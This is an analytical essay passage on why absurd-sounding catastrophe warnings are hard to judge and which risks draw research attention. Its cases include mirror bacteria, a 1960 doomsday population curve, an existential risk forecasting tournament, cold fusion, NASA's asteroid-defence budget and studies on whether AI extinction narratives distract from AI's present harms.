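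Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, traces warnings about mirror life to 1992, when chemists at Purdue University pointed out that escaped mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life. Biologists did not seriously examine the idea, because a mirror microbe seemed too far off. In 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to pick exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became a leading candidate. John Glass, who was there, recalled that everybody thought it was cool and that no immunologist was in the room.

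Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began studying the danger around the same time. In 2022 he described his fears to the microbiologist David Relman, hoping Relman would spot something he had missed. Relman took the argument to ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists with the same hope, but none of them could find a flaw. A larger group spent months trying to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence.

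They published their conclusions in *Science* in December 2024. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, give these grounds:

- Immune systems detect invaders largely through molecules that fit a particular handedness. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting that normally prepares a protein for immune recognition, and did not reliably trigger antibodies.
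- Bacteria constantly leak through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system usually clears them. Mirror bacteria might multiply instead.
- Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many predators might not be able to digest them.
- Some bacteria, including *E. coli*, can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, so mirror versions could find food outside a laboratory.

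The 38 scientists wrote that they could not rule out mirror organisms causing lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They did not call such a catastrophe likely, but they wrote that nobody should make mirror organisms unless compelling evidence of safety emerged.

Most of the scientists who signed the warning had started out sceptical. Some had professional reasons to hope the danger was unreal. Kate Adamala had shared a grant to explore mirror life, and Glass feared that his own 20 years of work had helped to make it possible. Their warning is stronger evidence than one from a campaigner who would have given it anyway, but weaker than a unanimous verdict, because scientists who examined the argument and stayed sceptical would not have signed.

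The molecular biologist Andrew Ellington stayed sceptical. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, he argues that mirror bacteria would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. He later told Ornes that the danger was about number 382 on his list of threats to humanity, but deserved more study. Other critics point out that certain sugar chains already exist in both mirror-image forms, and that immune systems recognise both.

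*Ecological constraints to mirror life* uses mathematical models of food supply and competition between species, and concludes that mirror organisms are highly unlikely to establish themselves widely. Agashe, Binder and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on “Ecological constraints to mirror life”*, reply that this result depends on assuming that mirror and natural bacteria die at the same rate.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that natural bacteria in a pond multiply and die at the same rate, 1.0 a day, and that viruses and predators account for 0.8 of that death rate. Mirror bacteria find less food and multiply at 0.4 a day. If they die as fast as the natural bacteria, they disappear. If viruses and predators don't kill them, they die at 0.2 a day and spread.

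Agashe and colleagues point out in their reply that the models allow an invasion once they include predators that attack only natural bacteria. The modellers regard this as a special case that applies mainly to damaged ecosystems or unusually strong predators. Agashe and colleagues answer that viruses and predators cause much of the bacterial death in surface waters and living soils. Five of the six had signed the original warning, so they are hardly neutral, but that doesn't affect whether their objection is correct.

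No one has reported a living mirror organism, and WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) repeats the estimate that the ability to make one is at least a decade away. Two of the original authors estimated 10 to 30 years in an article for Think Global Health. The warning has therefore been neither confirmed nor refuted. Scientists had discussed the danger informally for decades, but according to WHO nobody had assessed it thoroughly before 2024. Whether or not the warning proves right, treating the danger as too remote to examine was a mistake, because several countries had begun funding research toward mirror life.

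### A doomsday with a date

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* whose title gave the date of doomsday as Friday, 13 November 2026. They had fitted a curve to estimates of the world's population over two thousand years:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)<sup>0.99</sup>

As the year approaches 2026.87, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the predicted population approaches infinity. The three researchers had a sense of humour, and their prediction assumed that growth would continue as before, but they meant the warning seriously and wanted governments to control population. Many others worried too. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but famines in that decade killed far fewer.

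The curve was fairly accurate at first, giving 3.6 billion people for 1975, when there were actually about 4.1 billion. But population growth had begun to slow in the late 1960s as families had fewer children. For 2020 the curve gives about 27 billion people, and there were fewer than 8 billion. The predicted date of doomsday has now passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive.

Anyone who laughed at the forecast in 1960 was right that the population would not become infinite, but that was easy to know, since a planet can't hold infinitely many people. It was harder to know whether famine or contraception would stop the growth, and nobody could work that out from the absurdity of the curve. The forecast also shows how little early accuracy can prove. It matched the actual population for 15 years, but its later part depended on births in a way that those years had not tested.

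### The forecasting tournament

Unlike these people, the 169 participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave probabilities that can be scored, and 38 of their 172 questions now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened.

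| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Under the logarithmic score, a single forecaster who gave the superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad would lose 3.8 points, one who gave the experts' 8.6% would lose 2.5, and one who gave 50% would lose only 0.7. This seems to be a small example of Yudkowsky's complaint, with the same weakness of including only surprises. A benchmark can also have many possible scores, so a forecaster who knew nothing would not naturally have put 50% on the one that came up.

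The forecasters made the opposite mistake on green technology, overestimating its progress, and experts were further off than superforecasters. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts.

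Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were less accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

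In an earlier experiment described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Progress was again faster than both experts and superforecasters predicted. By the second year, machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters still guessed too low.

In the tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% among the AI experts. The superforecasters' underestimates on short-run questions don't show that this figure is also too low. The Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risks, so people who feared extinction had scored about as well as people who didn't.

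A few years without a catastrophe could hardly have distinguished between them anyway. If the chance of extinction by 2100 were 10% and spread evenly over time, the chance in the first three years would be only about 0.4%, so a forecaster who always predicted that nothing drastic would happen would score very well until something drastic did.

The speed of AI progress also explains only part of the disagreement. When superforecasters were asked to suppose that AI as capable as people would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of the probability of extinction from AI, but only to about 1%. Most of the remaining disagreement must come from different views about what such systems would do and whether people could stop them. Benchmark scores provide almost no evidence about either question.

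Superforecasters have since raised their estimates of AI's impact. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel that rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. In nine months the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The two groups now expect AI to have about the same impact. If superforecasters still think extinction is much less likely than experts do, expecting slow progress can no longer explain much of the difference.

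### Why there is no clean base rate

One could estimate how much to discount the next absurd-sounding warning by dividing the number of past warnings that came true by the number made, but both counts are badly distorted.

Forgotten warnings leave few records. Suppose people have made 1,000 absurd-sounding warnings, of which 10 were true. Historians remember 9 of the true ones, because they make good stories, and 20 of the 990 false ones. A reader of their histories would find that 9 of 29 warnings, or 31%, came true, when the real rate was 1%. Assigning every warning a 1% probability would score worse than saying "I don't know" if 31% came true, but far better at the real rate. Selective memory on that scale could by itself explain Yudkowsky's impression of the past.

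A warning that prevents a disaster may also never be counted among those that proved right. Before the year 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that stored years as two digits. Very little went wrong on 1 January. Many programmers think this shows that the repairs worked, while sceptics point out that countries which did much less also had few problems. The warning about mirror bacteria may become just as hard to judge. Ornes reports that UNESCO has recommended a global moratorium on making mirror cells, and that funders such as the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation have refused to finance work towards them. If everyone complies, people in 2060 will be unable to know whether the bacteria would have killed anyone, and some will probably call the warning hysterical.

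Chemists warned in 1974 that gases from spray cans and refrigerators could damage the ozone layer. Scientists found a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, before governments agreed to phase out the gases, so the damage confirmed the warning while there was still time to act. With an extinction risk, there might be no such early sign.

Any surviving civilisation will find that no past warning of extinction came true, however high the risk was. If 1,000 civilisations each ignored ten warnings, and each warning had a 5% chance of being true and fatal, about 600 civilisations would survive. All their historians would find that the ten warnings were false alarms, because nobody in the other 400 would be left to record a true one. Humanity's survival of every absurd-sounding warning so far is therefore much weaker evidence of low risk than ten false fire alarms would be.

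One way round this is to count how often warnings proved right about disasters that leave survivors, such as failed dams, harmful drugs and reactor accidents. But people who give these warnings have usually seen similar disasters before, and are probably right more often than people who warn about something unprecedented, so the result would be more of an upper limit than an estimate.

It would also help to write warnings down before anyone knows how they will turn out, each with a probability and a description of what would count as the warning proving right. The tournament has done this for its questions, and the next batch will have answers in 2030.

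## Which risks get research attention

Chemists pointed out the danger from mirror bacteria in 1992, but nobody assessed it thoroughly until 2024. There are too few researchers to study every risk at once, and two writers disagree about which ones are neglected. Price thinks ridicule keeps scientists away from risks that sound strange. Kuhlemann (2018), in *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit*, divides global catastrophic risks into "sexy" and "unsexy" ones, and thinks people neglect the unsexy ones, which are slow and complicated.

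Price's view implies that funders should look for serious ideas among those that respectable scientists avoid, while Kuhlemann's implies that they should be wary of any scenario that would make a good film.

### A centre to lend respectability

Price traces the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk to conversations in spring 2012 with the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Price said that people saw some of the subjects they wanted to study as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said this was why the project was important, because serious risks might be getting too little attention due to their reputation. The founders decided to use the good names of Cambridge and their supporters to counter that reputation.

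They hoped to help find out which neglected risks needed attention and which ones people could safely ignore, not to endorse every strange idea. In 2017 the centre held a workshop on risk and the culture of science, where researchers described working on controversial subjects, including nanotechnology risk, AI risk and cold fusion.

A famous university's backing makes a danger look more serious whether or not it is real, just as a picture of a red-eyed robot makes it look sillier. Relying on prestige therefore works only if researchers are also willing to drop the ideas that fail. Price's own long interest in cold fusion shows how hard that can be.

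### Cold fusion and the reputation trap

In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had measured unexplained heat in experiments with the metal palladium, loaded with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. They thought atomic nuclei were fusing, as they do in the Sun, but at close to room temperature. Many laboratories tried to reproduce the result and failed. A year later the editor of *Nature* published an editorial bidding the subject a "not fond" farewell.

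Although cold fusion would be a source of energy rather than a threat to humanity, Price uses it as an example because one kind of error is again much worse than the other. Investigating a false claim wastes a little money, while ignoring a true one could deprive the world of a clean source of power.

Price thinks cold fusion fell into a "reputation trap", meaning that anyone who examines it loses standing. Scientists ignore new positive results because they regard cold fusion as pseudoscience, and they regard it as pseudoscience because others failed to reproduce it in 1989. Price calls this reasoning circular, which is a little unfair, since the failures were real evidence and every further year without a reliable demonstration adds to that evidence. But it is a good objection to people who refuse to look at later experiments.

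There is reasonable evidence that the trap exists. Carl Gotzmer, chief scientist at a US Navy research centre, recalled that people who had tried cold fusion research considered it a "career ender". When a NASA team reported fusion inside a metal in 2020, one of its physicists stressed that the result was not cold fusion. Price suspected that the team was protecting its reputation.

Price was also much more hopeful about particular inventors than his argument required. One was Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who claimed to have a working reactor. An expert appointed to judge a year-long test reported that the reactor produced many times more energy than it used. Rossi's American backers didn't believe the report and refused to pay him an $89 million success fee. He sued them, and they settled in 2017. By then, Price had lost much of his confidence in Rossi.

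Price had made bets, at long odds, that within three years either Rossi or another inventor, Robert Godes, would produce fairly convincing evidence. In March 2019 he thought Godes had probably done so. A few months later three judges, all physicists, decided that neither man had. (They were more open to the idea that the field deserved serious attention.)

By January 2022 Price's favourite was Clean Planet, a Japanese company that had published a timeline of its progress towards a commercial heater. He asked readers to divide their credence among three explanations for the timeline: the devices worked, the company had made a large mistake, or someone was being deceptive. He gave the first at least 80%. A Japanese business website had reported that Clean Planet and a boiler manufacturer would build a prototype in 2022 and start selling boilers in 2023, but no boilers had reached the market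 by 2025.

Listing the explanations is sensible, but the answer depends heavily on how likely cold fusion seemed beforehand. Suppose someone initially gives cold fusion a 1% chance of working. She thinks some company would publish such a timeline with 50% probability if cold fusion works and 5% if it doesn't, because inventors and investors sometimes fool themselves. The timeline is ten times as likely if cold fusion works, which raises her odds from 1:99 to 10:99, or about 9%. To reach 80%, she would have to think the timeline was about 400 times as likely if cold fusion works.

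These figures are invented, but they show how Price could be right about investigating and wrong about what to believe. He suggested that a 5% chance would justify serious attention, and 9% is above that.

Several organisations have since paid for such investigations. Google spent about $10 million on research at several universities. The scientists reported in 2019 that they had found no evidence of the effect, although they had not achieved the conditions in which supporters expected it. The European Union gave two projects a total of about €9.7 million. In 2023 ARPA-E, an American agency that funds risky energy research, announced $10 million for eight projects, according to Nuclear News' *ARPA-E picks eight teams to prove—or debunk—low-energy nuclear reactions* (2023).

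The American projects look for other signs of nuclear reactions besides heat, because heat alone could come from ordinary chemistry or a measurement error. According to ARPA-E's project descriptions (2025), one team plans to combine neutron and gamma-ray detectors with a device that can measure heat to about a millionth of a watt. Texas Tech University received $1.15 million to study the materials closely and help other teams detect the products of nuclear reactions.

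In August 2025 *Nature*, which had done so much to discourage research on the subject, published an experiment by Curtis Berlinguette, who had led the Google-funded study, and his colleagues. The University of British Columbia's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025) describes their machine as a small particle accelerator combined with an electrochemical reactor. It fires deuterium into one side of a palladium target, which causes some fusion. Berlinguette says in *The Thunderbird Reactor* that using electricity to load more deuterium into the other side can raise the fusion rate by 15%.

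This does not vindicate Fleischmann and Pons, because the particles enter the metal at high energy, and physicists already knew that such collisions can cause fusion. Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025) also notes that the machine uses far more energy than it produces. But the researchers learned something about fusion that they might not have looked for had they dismissed the subject. The Google, European and American grants totaled roughly $30 million, while governments had committed about $25 billion to ITER, a giant conventional fusion reactor.

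Cold fusion therefore supports Price's claim that ridicule discourages research. It doesn't show that the ideas people ridicule are often right.

### Sexy and unsexy risks

Kuhlemann's typology rests on three contrasts, which Nathaniel Cooke summarises in an introduction to disaster research written for forecasters.

| | Sexy risks | Unsexy risks |
|---|---|---|
| Who studies them | One or a few obvious disciplines | Many disciplines, with no natural home |
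| How they arrive | Within hours or a few years | Gradually, while people get used to the damage |
| What drives them | Advanced technology is the cause, the cure or both | Mostly behaviour and attitudes |

In a conference talk, Kuhlemann (2018) called asteroid strikes, pandemics and a hostile AI takeover "sexy" risks, and climate change an "unsexy" one. She argued that sexy risks get more resources and air time, while people play down unsexy risks or describe them as some other kind of problem. She thought unsexy risks might be far more urgent.

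Kuhlemann's view resembles Bostrom's idea of good-story bias, but they disagree about which risks are dull. Bostrom's example of a risk that would make a bad film was sudden extinction without warning, but Kuhlemann would call many such risks "sexy".

Some of the attention that goes to sexy risks may also be reasonable. A neat risk, one that belongs to a single discipline, is often easier to study, so a given amount of money can reduce it more. An astronomer can find an asteroid and calculate its path decades ahead, but nobody can predict a gradual loss of trust in government that precisely. In the formula for Price's rule, a neat risk may have a larger *r*, the share of the risk that an investigation and the resulting action would remove. To establish a bias, Kuhlemann would need to show that neat risks get more money than this advantage justifies.

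Climate change also fits her claim poorly. In the 2010s the US government's climate research programme spent more than $2 billion a year, over ten times what NASA spent on asteroid defence in 2019, so slow and complex risks can attract research. Her claim is more plausible as a criticism of existential risk specialists, who write a great deal about AI and engineered viruses, than as a description of science in general.

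Cooke's main example is overpopulation, which she calls the most unsexy and pervasive of all global catastrophic risks. A growing population can exhaust water, soil and fisheries without any single event that people would recognise as a disaster. She reports that the vast majority of researchers on global catastrophe don't take the example seriously.

They have some good reasons. The United Nations projected in 2024 that the world's population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. The pressure on the environment also depends on what people consume and how they produce it, so counting people can be misleading. Even if growth did enormous harm, it isn't clear how it would lead to extinction or a permanent collapse. (Kuhlemann could answer that a catastrophe doesn't have to be existential to deserve attention. She questions whether existential risks really are so much more pressing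 than others.)

Overpopulation has received attention in the past, as Ehrlich's famous warnings show. The Indian government sterilised millions of people in the mid-1970s, many of them under pressure, and China introduced its one-child policy a few years later. Researchers who avoid the subject now may be reacting to failed predictions and to the harm governments did, rather than to a lack of drama. That reaction could still lead them to underestimate a real problem.

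### Boring apocalypses and movie plots

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, make a related criticism without relying on overpopulation. Their chapter, which they first presented in Cambridge in 2016, argues that researchers concentrate on single events that could kill everyone directly. Such an event would be enough to end humanity, but it isn't necessary. Several smaller problems could combine, over a longer time, to produce the same result. They write

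existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external danger, such as a volcanic eruption. Vulnerability is a weakness that makes people more likely to succumb to the hazard, such as a food system with few reserves. Exposure is the extent to which the hazard can reach that weakness. Cooke warns against putting numbers into a similar formula, because its parts overlap.

Suppose five unrelated hazards could each darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide, and each has a 0.2% chance of happening this century. If any happened, civilisation would have a 10% chance of collapsing permanently, so the total risk of permanent collapse is about 0.1%. Completely preventing one hazard would cut that total by a fifth, while building enough food reserves to halve the 10% chance would cut it by half and would also help if harvests failed for a reason nobody had listed.

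Bruce Schneier's complaint about "movie-plot" terrorism rests on similar reasoning. Guarding particular targets works only if governments guess the plot correctly. A government that spends billions protecting underground trains has wasted the money if terrorists bomb a bus. In 2006 he began a contest on his blog for the most frightening plot, partly to show how easy it is to invent one.

Schneier's argument is strongest when an attacker can switch targets. An asteroid can't change course in response to a defence, so preparing for this particular movie-plot scenario may be worthwhile. Specific defences also make sense when a hazard would overwhelm any general preparation. For example, food reserves would do little against a virus that killed nearly everyone or a machine that was trying to kill people.

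Liu and colleagues worry that simple technical solutions could also make politicians complacent. A government that has paid for research on AI safety may feel it has dealt with AI. They point out that weaker systems could contribute to disaster less directly. AI surveillance might help catch someone engineering a virus, but it could also strengthen a totalitarian government or reveal the position of nuclear weapons that a country relies on to deter attack. These are good reasons to study indirect routes to catastrophe, though they don't show that such routes are more likely than direct ones.

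In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) trace the narrow focus to the values of the field's founders. They describe a "techno-utopian approach" that combines three beliefs: that people should explore becoming something more than human, that the best future contains as much total well-being as possible, and that protecting the very long-term future is an overwhelming duty. They argue that, under Bostrom's definition, a billion years in which people lived sustainably and fairly but made no major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe.

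They also object that researchers in the field analyse threats one at a time, treat technological progress as if nobody could stop it, and rely too much on multiplying probabilities by values when the probabilities are little more than guesses. They recommend learning from disaster research and climate science, stating moral assumptions openly, and giving the public more say. They fear that the field could otherwise recommend responses that do more harm than good, which they call "response risk". The sterilisations in India show how a warning can lead to such harm.

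Unusual values may well influence which risks researchers choose to study. But as Cremer and Kemp acknowledge, a view isn't wrong just because few people share it. Someone can also worry about engineered viruses or AI without holding any of the three techno-utopian beliefs, simply because she doesn't want everyone to die. If she and a techno-utopian both put AI first, techno-utopian values can't fully explain why it ranks there.

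### From the giggle factor to planetary defence

Asteroids are a better test of the two claims because budget figures are available. By Kuhlemann's criteria, they are about as sexy as a risk can be, because they belong to astronomy, they strike suddenly, and technology might stop them. Two big Hollywood films of 1998, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, were also about impacts from space.

In November 2000, the Los Angeles Times editorial *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall* reported that NASA was spending only about $2 million a year looking for dangerous objects in space. The agency had promised Congress in 1995 that it would identify them all within ten years, but it was years behind. American astronomers blamed a "giggle factor", the tendency to snicker at asteroid warnings.

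The sum was small for the size of the risk. If a kilometre-wide asteroid would have killed a quarter of the 6 billion people then alive, Bostrom's rate of one impact every half a million years gives an average of 3,000 deaths a year. NASA was therefore spending less than $700 per expected death. Harry Atkinson, who led a British study of the danger, thought such impacts happened every 100,000 years, which would make the figure less than $140. He remarked that people would spend a lot to reduce an equal risk of an accident at a nuclear power station.

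The budget later grew enormously. *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) gives the figures and explains each increase. DART, which appears in the last two rows, was a mission to crash a spacecraft into an asteroid and change its path.

| Fiscal year | Budget | Share of NASA's total | What Dreier thinks helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $3.7 million | 0.02% | |
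| 2012 | $20.4 million | 0.11% | A plan to send astronauts to an asteroid |
| 2014 | $40.5 million | 0.23% | A plan to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon |
| 2017 | $60 million | 0.31% | Congress begins to fund DART |
| 2019 | $157 million | 0.73% | DART |

Several other explanations are possible. Better evidence that impacts are dangerous probably made the subject more respectable. In 1980 scientists proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs, and in 1994 astronomers watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter, a year before NASA made its promise to Congress. But better evidence can't explain why the money came when it did, because, as Dreier points out, the case for a thorough search was much the same in 2009 as in 2005.

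Close approaches don't explain well when spending rose either. In 2000 NASA withdrew a warning that an asteroid might hit the Earth in 2030, its second such reversal in two years, and such false alarms could easily have made people giggle more. In late 2004 astronomers briefly gave the asteroid Apophis a chance of almost 3% of hitting the Earth in 2029, but NASA's spending stayed below $4 million a year for the rest of the decade. In February 2013 a meteor exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia and injured about 1,500 people. Dreier thinks the explosion probably didn't cause the 2014 increase, because the White House had already settled on its budget request.

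Eleven years after the asteroid films of 1998, NASA was still spending less on the search for asteroids than on travel for employees at its headquarters. If the films helped the search at all, the effect was too weak or too slow to raise spending by much. The budget can't show whether they made more people aware of the danger or made it seem like fantasy.

In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find at least 90% of near-Earth objects 140 metres or more across by 2020, but it provided no money for the search. By January 2019 astronomers had found only about 40% of them. The legal duty was not enough to get the search done on schedule, but it gave officials something to cite when they later asked for money.

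Dreier's own explanation is that the search became useful for other purposes. In 2010 the Obama administration cancelled a plan to return astronauts to the Moon and proposed visiting an asteroid instead. NASA therefore needed to find suitable asteroids, and it mentioned this need when it requested a fivefold budget increase. He thinks DART interested Congress partly because the Maryland laboratory that would run the mission had no other planetary project ready.

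This is persuasive on timing, because the increases coincide with these plans and NASA cited the plans as reasons. It is weaker evidence about motives. Officials worried about impacts might have mentioned astronauts because they expected Congress to care more about astronauts than about impacts. A National Research Council report in early 2010 had also explained what more money would achieve. If politicians had still found the subject ridiculous, NASA might not have been able to use it to support its other plans.

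The increase of more than 4,000% is also easy to misread, because the 2009 budget was tiny and $98 million of the $157 million in 2019 went to DART. Spending on finding and tracking objects rose to $59 million, about 16 times the 2009 figure. In 2018 that spending fell from about $44 million to $35 million, while the total went up.

The mission most like a film got the most money, which is roughly what Kuhlemann would expect once a risk is respectable. The *Los Angeles Times* had recommended putting detection first, because an asteroid found early needs only a small push. But finding an asteroid is of limited use if nobody knows how to move it. In September 2022, DART hit a small asteroid that orbits a larger one and shortened the small asteroid's orbital period by about half an hour.

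### Counting papers

Bostrom complained in 2002 that scholars had written more about the life-habits of the dung fly than about existential risks. In 2013 he published a chart of the number of academic papers on several subjects, which showed far more on dung beetles than on human extinction. The comparison became a popular way to show how badly neglected the subject was. Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, literary scholars who criticise existential risk research, repeated the count with other search terms.

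The choice of search terms can greatly affect how much research a topic seems to get. Suppose 1,000 papers are about dung beetles, and all of them use the phrase "dung beetles". Another 2,000 are about nuclear winter, deadly viruses and asteroids, but only 5% of these mention "human extinction". Searching for the two phrases finds 1,000 papers on beetles and 100 on extinction, so beetles seem to get ten times as much research, even though there are twice as many papers on dangers that might cause extinction.

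Broader search terms have the opposite problem of including irrelevant papers. A search for "asteroid" finds papers on the chemistry of rocks, and one for "pandemic" finds papers on online teaching. Most research on flu has little to do with whether a virus could kill everyone. A narrow search can show that few scholars study extinction itself, which was probably true in 2013, but not that scholars ignored the dangers that might cause it.

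We could not work out how many papers there should be from even a perfect count, because that depends on how large each risk is and how much a further paper would help. Dung beetles may deserve a thousand papers, and extinction may deserve ten thousand or only a few hundred good ones. Counts are more useful for tracking one subject over time with the same search terms, although a rise can mislead if researchers start adding a fashionable phrase to work they would have done anyway.

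Funding is another measure of attention. Cremer and Kemp report that institutions focusing on existential risk have received hundreds of millions of dollars from philanthropists, although the field is still fairly small. NASA's planned asteroid spending for 2019 and 2020 was about $317 million, but most people wouldn't consider that spending part of the same field. A ranking of risks by funding can therefore change a lot depending on whether it includes government agencies.

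### Whether AI doom crowds out AI's present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) found little sign, in three experiments on the public, that talk of extinction distracts people from bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Critics have long complained that it does, and if dramatic risks take attention from duller ones, the effect should be visible in AI.

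Three groups of participants read five news headlines with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

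The doom headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on concern about immediate harms varied. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which would fit the critics' claim. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance.

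The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so one result in the critics' favour is not surprising. Even if none of the effects were real, about three or four results would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. After the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses, the 0.42-point fall narrowly missed significance.

The experiments are much weaker evidence about research funding than about public concern. Readers can worry about two risks at once, but money a foundation spends on one is unavailable for the other, and a minister may have time for only one AI bill. The experiments also didn't test the effects of years of such coverage.

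Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, consider whether talk of extinction could distract people by increasing investment in AI. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, while such talk became common, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. Even if the talk had brought in investment, some of that money could have gone to fixing present problems.

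Dramatic scenarios may not hold people's attention for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the warnings to their own lives. Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised more concern, a finding they checked with 1,063 respondents. If they are right, the public may pay more attention to ordinary harms than Kuhlemann's account suggests, whatever specialists do.

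Price thinks people should study both kinds of AI risk, and points out that decisions about today's systems can limit what is possible later. This is sensible when the same work helps with both, such as finding out why a model deceives its users, but funders still have to choose between projects that help with only one.

### Different stages of a risk's career

Price and Kuhlemann could both be right if ridicule matters most when a risk is new and drama matters more once the risk is respectable. At first, a researcher who takes up a strange subject may damage her career, however exciting the subject is. Later, when many respectable subjects compete for money, those with a clear story and something to build have an advantage.

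Asteroids fit this pattern fairly well. They were just as dramatic in 2000 as in 2019, but in 2000 astronomers were still complaining that people giggled at the subject. AI fits it too. In 2012 journalists illustrated the subject with killer robots, and by 2023 governments were discussing it at a summit. But the Cambridge centre was not the only cause of that change, because AI had also become much more capable, and evidence about a danger can overcome ridicule even without prestigious backers.

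Other cases don't fit. Climate change attracted much research despite being slow and complicated. Overpopulation was once front-page news but came to receive little attention, apparently because its most famous predictions failed. Cold fusion regained some respectability even though its central claim did not hold up.

Price's claim is better supported than Kuhlemann's, because scientists in several fields have said they feared ridicule or losing money because of it. But he hasn't shown that important risks are common among the subjects they avoid. Kuhlemann plausibly explains what existential risk researchers choose to study, but has much weaker evidence that science as a whole neglects slow risks, or that the difference in attention is a bias.

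These cases are also few, and writers chose many of them to illustrate a point. A fairer test would start with a list of risks that scientists had raised by a set date, such as 1990. People who didn't know what happened next would rate how silly and how dramatic each risk sounded at the time. Researchers would then count the papers and funding each risk received in every later year, and compare these with the best current estimate of its danger. If both claims are right, research should start later on risks that sounded silly, and once started, it should grow fastest on those that sounded dramatic.
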